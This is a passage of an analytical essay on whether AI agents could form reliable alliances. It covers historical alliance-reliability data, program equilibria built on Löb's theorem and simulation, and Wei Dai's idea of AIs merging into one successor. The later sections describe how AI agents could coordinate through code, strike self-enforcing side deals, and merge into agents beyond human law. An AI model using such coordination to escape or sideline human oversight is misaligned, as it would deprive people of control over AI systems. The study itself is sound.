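If war costs the challenger 0.4, a pledge of 0.7 is enough to stop it from making threats. The pledge deters the challenger through moral hazard, by making the target so ready to fight that the challenger no longer gains from a threat. There is no war, so the ally never has to send anything. A pledge of 0.4 leaves the two allies jointly worse off than either a larger pledge or none. The challenger still makes threats, the target fights three times as often as it would without help, and the ally has to send help each time. Benson and colleagues prove that when a large enough pledge could protect either state, the two never agree on one that is too small to do so.

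If war reduces the challenger's payoff by only 0.2, the challenger gains from making a threat even when the target is certain to fight. No pledge can deter it, and aid only leads the target into wars it would otherwise have avoided. Two states in this position sign no alliance, even though each could trust the other completely. If a pledge can protect only one of the two states, that state has to give real help in exchange if its partner demands it. The partner never has to act on its own promise, because the challenger never attacks the protected state.

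The amount of aid in the contract therefore determines whether boldness deters attacks or merely adds wars. But the right amount depends on the challenger's losses from a war, which everyone in the model is assumed to know. Allies who thought those losses were 0.4 when they were really 0.2 would promise each other aid of 0.7, deter nobody, and fight in nine crises out of ten. Enforcement would then do harm by holding them to a promise based on that mistake.

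### How often allies keep their word

To measure reliability, researchers list past wars, find the alliances whose terms applied to them, and check what each ally did. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) examined alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that allies kept their promises about 75% of the time. States were more likely to break their promises if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Major powers and nondemocratic states were also more likely to break theirs, which Leeds attributes to their facing milder consequences.

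Other researchers have reached very different figures. Storm (2023) compares several of these figures in *Measuring alliance reliability*, including one from a study by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann that extends the count to 2003. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* introduces a newer dataset that covers two centuries.

| Study | Period | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | up to 1965 | 27% and 23% |
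| Leeds | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | 200 years | about two thirds |

The studies from the 1980s measured only whether a state had joined its ally's war. But many alliances commit their members only to consult each other or to stay neutral, and many others apply only to certain enemies or places. In 2000, Leeds and colleagues first took the terms of each treaty into account, and the measured rate of kept promises rose to 74.5%.

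Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also took the terms of the alliances into account, but they included the years after 1945, when allies kept their promises much less often. Storm reports that their data contain 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and gives a rate of 14% that fits the later group. By these figures, allies kept 36 of the earlier promises (61%) and 6 of the later ones.

Much of that fall may come from the coding rules. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. An ally that only sent weapons or let its partner use its bases is therefore counted as having broken its promise, even if its help ended the crisis. They also count each alliance separately, so a single war can produce several violations. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* likewise reports lower reliability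 after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

The American record shows how much coding rules can distort the result. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States kept no alliance promises after 1945. Storm reviewed the cases and found five real tests. Two come from the same war, between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, but the United States did not enter a war. Almost all of its bilateral defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", so it is doubtful that the United States broke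 its word.

Reiter reads such wording literally and finds no clear violation of any alliance treaty since 1945, while another method finds that allies broke most of their promises over roughly the same period. The disagreement is mostly about what the treaties promised. A treaty that lets each member decide how to help is almost impossible to break, but it also gives the other members little to rely on.

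The earlier period is a better standard for comparison because treaties then stated military obligations more clearly. Leeds and colleagues' 74.5% includes promises not to attack an ally, which are presumably easier to keep than promises to fight for one, so the 61% in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data may be a closer estimate for defence pacts alone. A coalition of AI agents would have to keep its promises more than about 60% to 75% of the time to do better than states. In the opening example, which used invented numbers, an actor needed to be 60% sure of its ally before resistance was worth the risk. By that standard, historical allies were, on average, only just reliable enough.

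### Alliances that nobody attacks

All these figures describe alliances that failed to prevent a war. An aggressor that believes an alliance will hold is likely to leave its members alone, and the figures don't count alliances that were never tested. Storm calculates that war tested 53% of the defence alliances that were active before 1945 and only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain no test of NATO. The alliance invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attackers were not a state, and the data cover only wars between states.

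Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them, members would keep their word 95% of the time, and in the other 20, they would do so 40% of the time. Aggressors can roughly tell which is which, so they attack 4 of the reliable alliances and 10 of the unreliable ones. On average, allies keep 7.8 of these 14 promises, or 56%, although members of all 100 alliances would keep their word 84% of the time on average.

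The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the least reliable pairs of states, which never formed alliances. States avoid alliances with partners they don't trust, as the patrons in Yoder and Cohen's model do, and they avoid promises they expect to break. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Researchers who test AI agents can avoid both biases by putting any agents together and attacking every coalition they form, so it is risky to compare rates from the laboratory with rates from history.

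### Do allies drag each other into wars?

Most of the evidence on entrapment comes from the United States, which is at greater risk of it than most countries because it has promised to defend so many others. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined several decades of American conflicts and found that alliances had drawn the country into far fewer of them than many observers assume.

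Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They report that scholars have found no case of American entrapment in war, which they define as the United States fighting for an ally that had taken risks because an American promise emboldened it. They do think that alliances contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. They attribute these cases to entanglement, in which the United States wanted to protect its reputation for keeping its commitments or had come to treat an ally's interests as its own. Snyder's broader definition of entrapment could include some of these cases, so part of the dispute is about how to define the term.

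The danger may have been real despite the absence of cases. Priebe and colleagues find that the United States allied with states it considered risky, but protected itself by making its help conditional. It also tried to restrain allies by threatening to withhold military and economic aid, with mixed success. They add that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. If these precautions explain the good record, that record would not carry over to allies that made unconditional promises.

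Onea replies that scholars should look for "classic entrapment", in which a weak state draws in a protector that it knows does not want to fight. They have usually looked for moral hazard, in which an ally takes risks because it is sure of rescue. In classic entrapment, the weak state deliberately puts itself in danger of defeat, so that the protector must either intervene or let a rival take something valuable. In 1853, for example, Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman government refused and drew Britain in step by step. Britain intervened in January 1854, although no treaty required it to, and signed a formal alliance only after the fighting had started.

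This is one case, which Onea chose because it seemed the most promising. The strategy worked because Britain had no treaty that said where its support would stop. This partly supports the critics, and Onea agrees with them that formal alliances seldom entrap their members. Clear limits therefore seem to be a good defence against entrapment.

Strong states can also draw weak ones into their wars. The political scientist Marina Henke describes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Europe's geopolitical awakening has begun* how Britain sent troops to Korea in 1950 against the advice of its military chiefs, because the American secretary of state had warned that refusal would damage relations. No treaty obliged Britain to go, but it went because it depended on the United States for much else. When President Trump asked European governments to join the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, they refused and said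 they would defend only their own citizens, bases, partners and shipping. Henke's main explanation is that they no longer consider American support worth almost any sacrifice.

### Pakistan and the Mecca pact

The same war tested a new alliance whose wording sounded unconditional. In September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia agreed to treat aggression against one as aggression against both. According to *Heightened Threats Test the Pakistani-Saudi Defense Pact*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, Pakistan was cautious when Iranian missiles and drones began to hit Saudi Arabia. It condemned the attacks on both Iran and Saudi Arabia, and warned Iran that the pact might come into effect. In April 2026, while hosting talks between Iran and the United States, it sent Saudi Arabia a squadron of fighter jets, air defence units and thousands of soldiers. Iran now risked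 killing Pakistani troops if it attacked. The deployment also weakened Pakistan's own defences against India, which made its commitment to Saudi Arabia more believable, although its jets probably never fought Iran.

On 7 August Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed a joint defence agreement, known as the Mecca pact, to strengthen "collective deterrence against any act of aggression", according to Khattak's *Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Turkey Sign Joint Defense Pact Amid US-Iran Tensions*. It declares an armed attack on one to be an attack on all. A month later the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, struck Saudi cities and energy installations. Pakistan's defence minister said the pact bound his country and there should be no ambiguity about it, as Business Standard's *Pakistan pledges to honour security pact if Saudi Arabia attacked* (2026) reported on 9 September. The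 next day a foreign ministry spokesman said Pakistan was not discussing a military response and would act when the "time comes", according to Business Standard's *No military response discussed under Mecca pact over attacks on Saudi* (2026).

In October Turkey and Pakistan did agree to send forces to Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey, Pakistan to deploy forces to Saudi Arabia amid Houthi attacks* (2026). AGSI describes Pakistan as supporting Saudi operations against the Houthis by mid-October. At talks in Islamabad in late November, both countries again pledged their support and called for diplomacy, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistan, Turkey pledge to support Saudi Arabia against Houthi attacks* (2026).

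On 10 September an observer might have recorded the pact as abandoned, but in November would probably have recorded it as kept, though slowly. A clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all does not by itself determine when or how the others must respond, and Pakistan used that freedom to avoid a break with Iran. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, the Houthi attacks would not count as a test of the pact because the Houthis are not a state.

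## The view that AI agents could bind themselves by reading each other's code

Pakistan's pact with Saudi Arabia did not specify when or how Pakistan would respond to an attack, so the Saudi government had to wait to find out. A program's text, by contrast, determines what the program will do with a given input. If AI agents could read each other's programs before an attack, each could make its help depend on what the others' programs would do. Game theorists have shown that such conditional commitments can make cooperation stable even between players who meet only once and have no court or reputation to enforce it.

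### Cooperating with copies

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the others' code and then acts on the player's behalf. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that makes cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at it again, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). It has one rule:

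```
if the partner's program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

In Oesterheld's version of the game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both players submit the copy-checking program, the texts match and both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The threat works without a second round because each program already contains the response to a different program when play begins.

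Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only its own program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any pair of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in the original game is still an equilibrium when players choose programs instead of actions. Letting agents read each other's code therefore makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium but does not rule out mutual defection.

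Tennenholtz proved a much more general result in 2004, of a kind that game theorists call a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff, which is 1 in this Prisoner's Dilemma, is the most it can get when all the other players act to minimize its payoff. Tennenholtz showed that, for any number of players, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can achieve, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. For an alliance, this means that many divisions of the burden could be stable once the members had agreed on one.

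The copy-checking program is a poor basis for an alliance. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that it defects against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, which doesn't affect what the program does. Two developers who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on every character of the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A developer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to judge each of them in advance. Developers also update AI agents often, and every update would suspend the alliance until every member had adopted it.

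### Proving that a partner will cooperate

A sturdier program would respond to what its partner does, however the partner's code is written. The obvious method is to run the partner's program and observe the result. But if the partner's program does the same, each run starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this by having programs search for proofs, meaning formal arguments that a computer can check line by line. They call their basic program FairBot, and credit the central result about it to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Later authors call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

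```
DupocBot(k), given a partner's program:
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one proves "the partner cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its partner will cooperate. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, that partner will cooperate, so no partner can exploit DupocBot.

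Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, provided that *k* is large enough. This is hard to predict because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other has a proof about it, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and about 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both would defect.

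The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. A proof system generally can't prove, for a given statement, that if the statement has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever the system can prove this, it can also prove the statement itself. One such statement is "both DupocBots cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. This conditional follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate.

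Critch and colleagues explain in words how the proof avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents can verify this sentence, they can also verify that they will cooperate. Verifying that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, so the sentence is true. This reasoning verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch proved a version for programs that must stop searching at some point.

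CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") has the opposite default, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. But two CupodBots with a large enough *k* defect against each other, because Löb's theorem also applies to the statement "both defect". Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it in 2026. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and they show that two programs related in this way must take opposite actions when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They also checked the result in Lean, a proof-checking language. Agents that cooperate until they see evidence of defection could therefore do badly once everyone can read everyone's code, while agents that refuse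 to cooperate until they have proof could do well.

Searching through every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that programmers could avoid this by supplying the right proof to check first. A greater difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the partner's program if it is a large neural network.

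Governments could in principle use the same reasoning. Critch and colleagues describe a "cooperative affidavit", in which two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Nothing enforces the affidavit. It works only if each institution already has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. Allied governments would find this hard to arrange, because a cabinet has no fixed policy for an ally to inspect.

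### Running the partner's program

In 2019, Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work between two players. The program, called ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation either cooperates immediately, with probability ε, or starts another simulation. The chain therefore eventually ends in cooperation, which each earlier program copies. If ε is 0.1, a chain contains nine simulations on average.

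A partner that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is below two thirds. With ε at 0.1, defection yields only 1.3 on average, but the defector still exploits the program one time in ten, which never happens to DupocBot. The program's advantage is that it doesn't need to analyze its partner's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it therefore works even with programs that are hard to interpret, such as neural networks.

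### Do differently written programs cooperate?

Allied agents would probably come from different developers, who might choose different methods. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different proof systems. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that DupocBot, the ε-grounded program and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, while the copy-checking program cooperates with none of them. DupocBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program, for example, because that program copies whatever DupocBot does. DupocBot is therefore in effect facing a copy of itself, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

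This compatibility depends on the probabilities the programs use. One of them, PrudentBot, defects against partners that would cooperate with anyone. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its partner would probably defect against a program that always defects. If PrudentBot sets the required probability at 95%, it defects against an ε-grounded program with ε at 0.1, because that program defects against a constant defector only 90% of the time. This happens even though both programs were designed to cooperate with conditional cooperators.

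Strategies can also clash because the people who wrote them disagree about who deserves help. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament between nine strategies, each a short document in plain English. One player at a time decided whether to share a sum or take it all, and a language model worked out that player's choice from the two documents. One strategy, Cooperation Coalition, refused to share with anyone who shared with exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shared. The two finished second and third, yet each took everything when it met the other. Chivalry punishes any strategy that punishes unconditional generosity, as Cooperation Coalition does. Two AI agents could clash in the same way if one refused to ally with anyone who protected free-riders and the other refused to ally with anyone who would abandon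 the defenceless.

Programs have also become much better at reading one another. Glass reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read their opponents' code, attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played at random. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. At 88% accuracy, an agent with two allies would read both correctly about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Newer models may well do better, but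 a language model's reading is still a judgement, without the guarantee that a proof gives.

### A defence program for three

Suppose agents A, B and C fear an expansionist agent X. Each could submit this program, which adapts DupocBot to an alliance:

```
Given the other members' programs and a record of events:
    if the record does not show that X attacked a member first:
        stay out
    search all proofs of up to k characters
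    if one proves "given this record, both other members fight":
        fight
    otherwise:
        stay out
```

If X attacks first, all three fight. Let *A* stand for "A fights", and likewise for *B* and *C*, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Leaving aside the limit on length, the code guarantees that

□(*B* and *C*) → *A*,

□(*A* and *C*) → *B*,

□(*A* and *B*) → *C*.

A proof that all three programs fight would also prove that any two of them do. If such a proof exists, each program finds a proof that the other two fight, so all three fight. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist. Barasz and colleagues give the same argument for two FairBots; this version adds a third member.

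Each member fights only if it can prove that the others will, which protects it from being abandoned. This protection matters, for example, when the payoffs are those in the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the opening example and two members can't win without the third.

| What A does when X attacks | If B and C have promised to fight regardless | If B and C run the defence program |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | A gets 10, B and C get 10 | A gets 10, B and C get 10 |
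| Stay out | A gets 12, B and C get −20 | A gets −2, B and C get −2 |

A does best by deserting when the allies rely on ordinary promises. If they use the defence program instead and A stays out, B and C find no proof that A will fight, so they don't start a war they would lose. A then gains nothing by staying out, because it can no longer benefit from a defence that others provide.

The program also removes the holdout's incentive to refuse in the free-riding example, where it got 6 by refusing to sign the contract and only 5 by signing. If the other three states run programs that join only when everyone provably joins, refusing is worth 0. This works only because the others really would stay out, so if a fault in one member's code, or complexity alone, keeps the others from finding a proof, nobody is defended. The members could relax the rule so that each fights if at least one other does.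 The alliance would then survive the loss of a member, but where two defenders are enough, the third could again leave the fighting to them. A member that visibly locked in its refusal before the others wrote their programs might also pressure them into relaxing the rule.

The requirement that X attacked first protects the members from entrapment. If A starts a war with X, the record shows it, and B and C stay out. A can read this in their code beforehand, so it has no reason to expect a rescue. Snyder's dilemma arose because a firmer promise made an ally bolder. Here the promise is completely firm if X attacked first but doesn't apply otherwise, and no member can reinterpret it during a crisis.

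The limits must still be well chosen. A rule about who attacked first is easy to apply, but a member could provoke X into striking, much as the Ottoman government drew Britain into war by defying Russia. A rule about provocation would cover this, but the programs would then have to settle the question of who provoked whom, on which the powers of 1914 disagreed. The proof also covers only what the programs do with a given record of events, and that record could be false. Finally, the proof protects the members only if they have read the programs that will actually run. Otherwise, a member could make an undetectable deviation, a change in what it will do that leaves everything its partners can observe unchanged.

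### Why simulation is harder with three

The defence program relies on proofs, which are probably out of reach for agents built on large neural networks. Simulation would suit those agents better, but Cooper and colleagues show that the simple version fails with more than two players.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If ε is 0.1, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 more, and by the tenth level the average is above 350. The process has only about an 11% chance of ever finishing. It would be certain to finish if ε were at least one half, but each program would then cooperate unconditionally at least half of the time.

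Each program could instead pick one other player at random to simulate. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player punishes defection by defecting in turn, which hurts everyone. The method fails when the players have to punish a particular culprit. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may be the culprit, or it may be punishing player 3 after simulating player 3 and seeing it defect. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish. An agent that saw an ally's program refuse to fight could have the same problem, because the ally might be deserting or reacting to someone else's desertion.

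Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of imaginary rounds already played. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list, which places them in earlier rounds. Each simulation is therefore closer to round zero than the one that started it, so the process stops. The simulations also give the program a record of what every player did in each earlier round, including who defected first. If the program stores each result instead of recomputing it, the average running time is finite too. This approach recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem, since any achievable payoffs can be stable if every player gets more than its minimax payoff.

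Without shared randomness, programs that work only by simulating each other can make full cooperation stable only in some games. Cooper and colleagues prove that no such programs can do this in a game where three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects by running off with the gold can get 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three receive 9, but a lawyer hired by only one of them can't stop a thief. Suppose one pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. Each of the others independently detects this in simulation at most three quarters of the time, so they both hire the lawyer at most nine times in sixteen. The thief averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the thief still averages about 10.66.

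A folk theorem still holds without the shared list when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. Joint defence doesn't meet this condition, because B's decision to fight is worth much more to A if C fights too. A coalition that relied on simulation might therefore need a public source of random numbers that neither its members nor the aggressor could manipulate.

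### A separate peace

All these equilibria are Nash equilibria of the program game, so no player can gain by changing its program alone. Two allies could still gain by changing their programs together, for example by agreeing to leave the third to the aggressor.

Suppose X offers B and C a share of A's resources, worth 12 to each, if both stand down. B has no reason to drop its defence program alone, because A and C would then stay out too and B would get −2. But B and C each gain 2 if they drop their programs together, so the alliance breaks up even though the three defence programs are a program equilibrium.

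In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their choices together so that every member gains. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) proves a theorem about deviations by single players and leaves deviations by groups as an open problem. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) describes a group deviation among machines, in which automated cars can break a Nash equilibrium between two routes by forming an exclusive club.

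Strong equilibrium may be too strict a standard, because some of the deals it guards against would collapse anyway. Suppose B and C could agree to desert A, but B could then get 14 by betraying C as well. C would foresee this and refuse the deal. B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues introduced a weaker standard, coalition-proof equilibrium, in 1987. As *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) explains, it has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations, in which the deviating group has no reason to break up in turn. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, but an alliance can be coalition-proof without being a strong equilibrium.

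Among states, distrust between potential traitors can help hold an alliance together. An alliance of agents that read each other's code could lose this protection. B and C could write their separate peace as two programs, each of which stands down if and only if the other provably does. The same method that made the alliance firm would make this deal self-enforcing, though such a deal would have collapsed among states.

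The members could guard against this by agreeing in advance to forfeit something if they desert. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of players, who can sign contracts before play that lower their own payoffs if they act less cooperatively. It proves that such contracts can make full cooperation a strong equilibrium. Any group that deviates also ends up with a smaller total payoff, so its members can't make deviation worthwhile by compensating one another. An aggressor, however, can add money from outside. A forfeit of just over 2 would keep B and C from accepting the offer of 12, but if X offered 30, the forfeit would have to exceed 20. The members also need a way to collect the forfeit.

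Some situations have no strong equilibrium. Suppose three victorious allies must divide 30 units of captured resources by majority vote. If they plan to take 10 each, two of them can agree to take 15 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of those two 16 and keep 14. Whatever the division, two of the allies can both gain by agreeing on a different one. Barasz and colleagues list a similar bargaining problem among their open questions, and remark that it is easier to imagine two agents cooperating by reading each other's code than three agreeing on a split.

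### Agreeing on the terms

Two agents that both want a pact may still fail to make one if they want different terms. This is more likely because, under the folk theorem, so many arrangements can be stable. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

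If each side expects the other to submit a program that proposes the time its own side prefers but yields to a program that never yields, the best reply is a program that never yields. Both sides then submit one, and both get 0. The programs can read each other's code, but by then it is too late for either side to write a different one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default plan and a set of alternatives that it will accept if the default plans clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap, and otherwise they follow their defaults. A program's set of alternatives can depend on the other program, so an agent can compromise with a stubborn partner without settling for less from a generous one.

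This guarantees each side a minimum. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by accepting alternatives that give everyone no less than their worst efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1 for each side instead of 0, and the sides don't have to agree on a particular compromise beforehand. The proof assumes that each side expects no punishment for being willing to renegotiate, and that the programs can recognise one another's renegotiation code. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be improved, because some beliefs would still leave the sides with no more than the minimum.

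In an alliance, that minimum may be worth very little. Suppose two agents would gain 20 in total by resisting X together, and could split the gain in any proportion by adjusting how they share the burden. Every split is efficient, including one that gives all 20 to the other agent, so each agent's guaranteed minimum is 0, which is what it would have had without the alliance. Even if the two agents understood each other's code completely, they could still fail to resist X because each held out for a larger share.

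## The view that AI agents would merge their goals instead of allying

Allies that read each other's code are still separate agents, so two of them can make a separate peace and any of them can hold out for better terms. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has argued since 2008 that AI agents could instead replace themselves with a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals. This would remove the risk of desertion, because the agents would no longer be separate.

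### Building a successor

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, which are what an organisation loses when the people who run it pursue their own interests. The merged company bears agency costs for as long as it exists.

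Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would be much more attractive to them. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no interests of its own, so there would be no continuing agency costs. Allies have to keep checking on each other, but merging AIs only need to verify once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. Both AIs can watch what goes into a machine they build together, while an existing AI could show its partner one program and run another.

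Dai later called this procedure "secure joint construction", crediting the idea to Tim Freeman, and sketched it as a game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Players can then let a machine make their moves for them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the machine cooperates for both players if they both sent the same program and handed over their moves; otherwise it defects. Neither player gains by backing out. The players don't need to know what code the other was running before, but they do have to trust the service.

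Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, to gain as much as possible from cooperation. Minds that could not merge might get the same result by each rewriting itself to pursue a common utility function, if a trusted third party could verify the changes. Dai expected this process to produce ever larger groups, or "borgs", but thought it might stop when only two were left, because no third party would remain. Suppose A, B and C face an expansionist agent X. C could supervise while A and B rewrote themselves, but when the combined A and B wanted to join with C, the only outsider left to supervise would be X.

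This limit applies to agents that rewrite themselves. Agents that build a new machine together don't need a third party if each can check the construction for itself.

### What would happen to abandonment and entrapment

In the opening example, an agent had to be at least 60% sure its ally would join in before resisting. A merged agent doesn't depend on an ally, so it compares joint resistance, worth 10 to each of the original agents, with standing aside, worth −2, and resists. It also cannot leave the resisting to an ally or accept a bribe from X to abandon one.

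As for entrapment, the merged agent counts the interests of both founders, so it fights over B's quarrel only if the war is worth it to the two combined. Suppose the war would be worth 12 to B and −15 to A. With equal weights, the merged agent values it at the average, −1.5, and stays out. If the war were worth −8 to A, the average would be 2 and the merged agent would fight. A's original goals would then suffer for the sake of B's, as they might in an alliance, but no separate A would be left to object. A would have accepted this possibility when it agreed to the merger, in return for similar sacrifices by B.

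The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson doubted that coordination would become so easy, since agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly. For example, a merged agent running on thousands of machines could act at cross purposes if an attack cut the machines off from one another. Better networks or prior planning could reduce this kind of communication failure, but they would not remove an ally's wish to desert.

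### Adding up two goals

If A's goals have a bargaining weight of *w*, the merged agent maximises

*U* = *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the two original utility functions. (Bargaining weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.) Suppose the agents could carry out any of three joint plans:

| Joint plan | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
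|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The merged agent picks the middle plan if the weights are equal, and the first plan if they are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A bargaining weight is therefore not a share of the proceeds. Any weight for A between one third and two thirds leads to the middle plan. Above two thirds, the merged agent picks the first plan, which leaves B with one point instead of seven.

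A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason for the merged agent to add up its members' utilities rather than combine them in another way. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) is about how to judge what is good for a society. According to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018), Harsanyi built on the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. The theorem assumes that each member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that the group prefers one option to another if every member does. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions.

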